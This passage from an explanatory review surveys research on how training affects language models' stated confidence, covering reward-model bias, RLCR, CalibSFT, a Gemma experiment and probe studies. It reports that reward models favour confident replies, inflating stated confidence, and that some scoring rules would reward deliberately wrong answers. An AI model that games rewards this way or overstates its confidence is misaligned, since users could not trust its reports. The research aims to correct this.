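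AUROC is more useful than ECE for testing whether information has carried over to new questions, because it depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. A lower ECE isn't enough evidence, since an overconfident model can usually achieve one just by stating lower probabilities throughout.

### Preference training and high confidence

Developers usually train a chatbot first on example answers and then on human preferences. In the second stage, a separate reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies often scores the chatbot's replies. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models, Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B, before and after preference training. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings covered more of the scale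 before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of replies that differed only in the confidence score at the end, which was 0 to 3 in one and 7 to 10 in the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the higher confidence score, even for replies that had lost the original comparison.

Leng and colleagues write that standard preference training made calibration worse, but their figures don't clearly support this. For Llama3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the twelve combinations of question set and prompt, mainly because accuracy rose. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA when the model answered without reasoning first. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average stated confidence. Otherwise the sum is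 an upper limit on that average.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.589 |
| Then preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.582 |
| The same, with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.511 |
| The same, with a corrected reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 81.6% | 0.584 |

The model was already very confident after training on example answers, and standard preference training seems to have raised its confidence by only about a point. The increase was much larger when some training prompts asked for a confidence score, which let the reward model's bias affect the score directly. Stated confidence then rose to nearly 100% and became almost useless for identifying wrong answers.

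For the corrected reward, the researchers first scored the reply without its confidence statement, giving a score $\hat r$. They compared this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores and adjusted the reward according to the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)\left(s-\tfrac12\right)$$

High confidence raises the reward for a better-than-average reply and lowers it for a worse-than-average one. Training with this reward cut the ECE to 0.046, but the AUROC was no higher than before preference training. The model had become less confident, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

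These results are evidence against the idea that preference training generally pulls stated probabilities toward 50%. But the questions were mostly about mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the models may still have learned to be cautious on contested topics.

### What developers ask for

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The company also considers deliberately vague or noncommittal answers dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, so Claude shouldn't answer 50% just to avoid taking a position. By default, though, Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself, which a reader could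 mistake for uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends the models in its products to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Express uncertainty" among the spec's guidelines.

These are statements of intent, and a developer who wants calibrated answers could still use a reward model that scores confident ones higher. To find out whether such a document changes stated probabilities, a researcher would have to compare models trained with and without it.

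### A reward for the honest probability

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For reasoning models, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ and receives

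$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-p)+(q-p)^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating $q=p$, which gives $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, stating those probabilities gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09.

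With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The reward for correctness removes that incentive, but it would not if the penalty were the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and said so would then average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, which is less than the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

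Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment they used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer. They then tested it on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

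| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered ECE on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose by 23 points, but raised it on the other question sets. On both, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and accuracy and ECE added up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the model wrote 100% after every answer. The reward didn't depend on stated confidence, and the model hadn't been stating any during training, so the rise in confidence was a side effect.

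RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. AUROC increased about as much on the other question sets as on HotpotQA, which suggests that the model learned to express information it already had.

The model trained only for correctness produced token probabilities that helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence didn't reflect this information. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with RLCR. On the other question sets, token probability had an AUROC of only 0.60, so it can't fully explain RLCR's 0.68.

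The written analysis of uncertainty accounts for some of RLCR's better calibration. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness also helped, but that model's ECE, 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere, was still higher than the RLCR model's without the analysis.

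Damani and colleagues also trained a second model of the same size to judge whether the first model's solutions were right. Its AUROC was 0.66 on HotpotQA but 0.58 on the other datasets. Training the model to rate its own answers therefore seems to have generalized better to the other datasets than training a separate judge, although RLCR also changed the answers being rated.

The trained model's stated probabilities still weren't fully coherent. Its confidence in different answers to the same HotpotQA question added up to about 1, but on other question sets the total was often higher. The reward covered only one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how training would affect a distribution over several listed options.

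### When the model rarely tries other numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward a stated probability if the model writes it during training. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 0.5 on mathematics problems, and they argue that this narrow range makes later training less effective. They call the distribution of stated confidences before training the model's confidence prior.

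Suppose the model can write $K$ different confidence values. It writes value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that value earns an expected reward $u_i$. The average reward is $J=\sum_i\pi_iu_i$. If $\eta_i$ is the output-layer score for value $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i(u_i-J)$$

This derivative, or gradient, determines how strongly training changes the score. It is small when $\pi_i$ is small, even if value $i$ would earn a much higher reward than the other values.

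Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% in 98% of its runs, 60% in 1% and 30% in 1%. Under the Brier penalty, the gradient for the correct figure of 30% is about 0.004. If the model wrote all three figures equally often, the gradient would be about 0.057, or 14 times as large.

In practice, the problem is partly luck in sampling. The training method compares several responses to each question. If a figure has a 1% chance of appearing in a response, about 92% of groups of eight responses won't contain it. When it does appear, the method rescales the rewards within the group, which can make the change larger than the formula gives. The formula is therefore a reason to expect slow learning, but it can't be used to calculate the exact rate.

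Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems and found that it still used only a few different confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC did not improve during this training, although in their benchmark results average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.719 before RLCR to 0.824 after. Starting with a narrow range of confidence values seems to limit what the model learns but not prevent it from learning.

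Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and calculate the share $q_x$ that are right. Each response then gets a target confidence

$$c^*=\tfrac12q_x+\tfrac12z$$

where $z$ is again 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts, right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, so the targets are correct for the question as a whole but also distinguish between responses.

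The model got many questions right either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore drew the same number of examples for each target value. They trained the model on the confidence statements from every response, but on the reasoning only from correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn mistakes.

The table gives averages for eight sets of mathematics problems and eight other sets, mostly of factual questions.

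| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

As in the experiment by Damani and colleagues, rewarding only correctness lowered ECE on problems similar to the training problems and raised it on other problems. Starting with CalibSFT improved both ECE and AUROC for RLCR and the four other methods Wang and colleagues tried. Starting with CalibSFT also helped when the model stated its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high".

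On the other question sets, CalibSFT alone improved calibration, cutting ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but it lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's stated probabilities were closer to its accuracy on average but less useful for telling its correct answers from its errors.

These results are weaker evidence of hidden information than those of Damani and colleagues. Combining CalibSFT and RLCR raised AUROC by 0.144 on mathematics but by only 0.056 on the other question sets. One possible reason is that Qwen3-8B had less to gain, because its confidence was already fairly informative before training, while the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's was close to useless.

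### A failed experiment on Gemma

The choice of training examples can determine whether a model learns anything about its errors. Cacioli preregistered an experiment to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, which was nearly always at the top of the scale. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

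Training used only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Almost all had high targets, so the model learned to write high numbers and got no practice with low ones. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change he hadn't planned. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with the targets shuffled among the questions, had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets rather than from practice in writing numbers.

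The new probabilities were still crude. The model wrote 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. This gives an ECE of about 0.18. The targets explain this pattern, because on 85% of the training questions Gemma had been right in either all ten samples or none.

Cacioli set the training targets by counting how many of ten sampled answers were correct, though he describes the training as compressing the agreement among the samples into a single number. If a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its answers would agree perfectly, but its target would be 5%. The training therefore used the answer key, which a model sampling its own answers wouldn't have.

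The model may nevertheless have contained information about which answers were right before this training. A probe in the middle layer of the original Gemma separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.837, higher than that of the probabilities the model wrote after training. The probe was also trained on questions with known answers.

Evidence from other subjects is less clear. On MMLU, which wasn't part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which better confidence estimates don't easily explain, and the model had also started to format its answers differently. The control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 MMLU questions, so it isn't a fair comparison there. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions was still about 7.5 points lower than before training. Cacioli calls the result exploratory because it comes from one run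 of one small model.

### What the trained confidence tracks

A model trained to predict its accuracy might learn how well it does on particular subjects, or learn to detect how settled its answer is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tried to separate the two in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The training changed the models' internal workings and added a probe that gave the prediction, so the models didn't write it as text.

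For each question, the researchers defined accuracy as the token probability of the correct option. They also measured how concentrated the token probabilities were, using $C=1-F$, where $F$ is their flatness over the options (their entropy divided by its maximum). An even split has a $C$ of 0. If a model gives 94% to a wrong option and 2% to each of the other three, including the correct one, its accuracy is 0.02 but its $C$ is 0.79. The model should predict a low accuracy here if it can detect its errors, but a high one if it can only detect how settled its answer is.

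Before training, the models' written confidence correlated at 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of written numbers.

In medicine, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy it would get by splitting its answers evenly among the four options, although its accuracy was often lower. In arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

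Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions were similar to the training ones, while the held-out medical questions came from different specialties. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and general science, the predictions followed concentration more closely than they followed accuracy. Across individual questions, predictions were also closer to concentration the further a question was from the training data. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

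The models also learned to track concentration before accuracy during training. The researchers then moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, where it could no longer read the output probabilities directly. The probe still tracked concentration but mostly stopped tracking accuracy.

On this account, a model can learn how accurate it is on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar ones it relies on how strongly it favours an answer. The strength of that preference reflects the model's uncertainty and usually helps to predict accuracy, because strongly favoured answers are more often right, though it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

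This may also explain why RLCR improved AUROC on new kinds of question but left many confident errors. Damani and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and Yax and colleagues studied small models that chose among listed options without reasoning. A direct test would train a model to state its confidence, then check that confidence on new questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. If Yax and colleagues are right, it should stay high.
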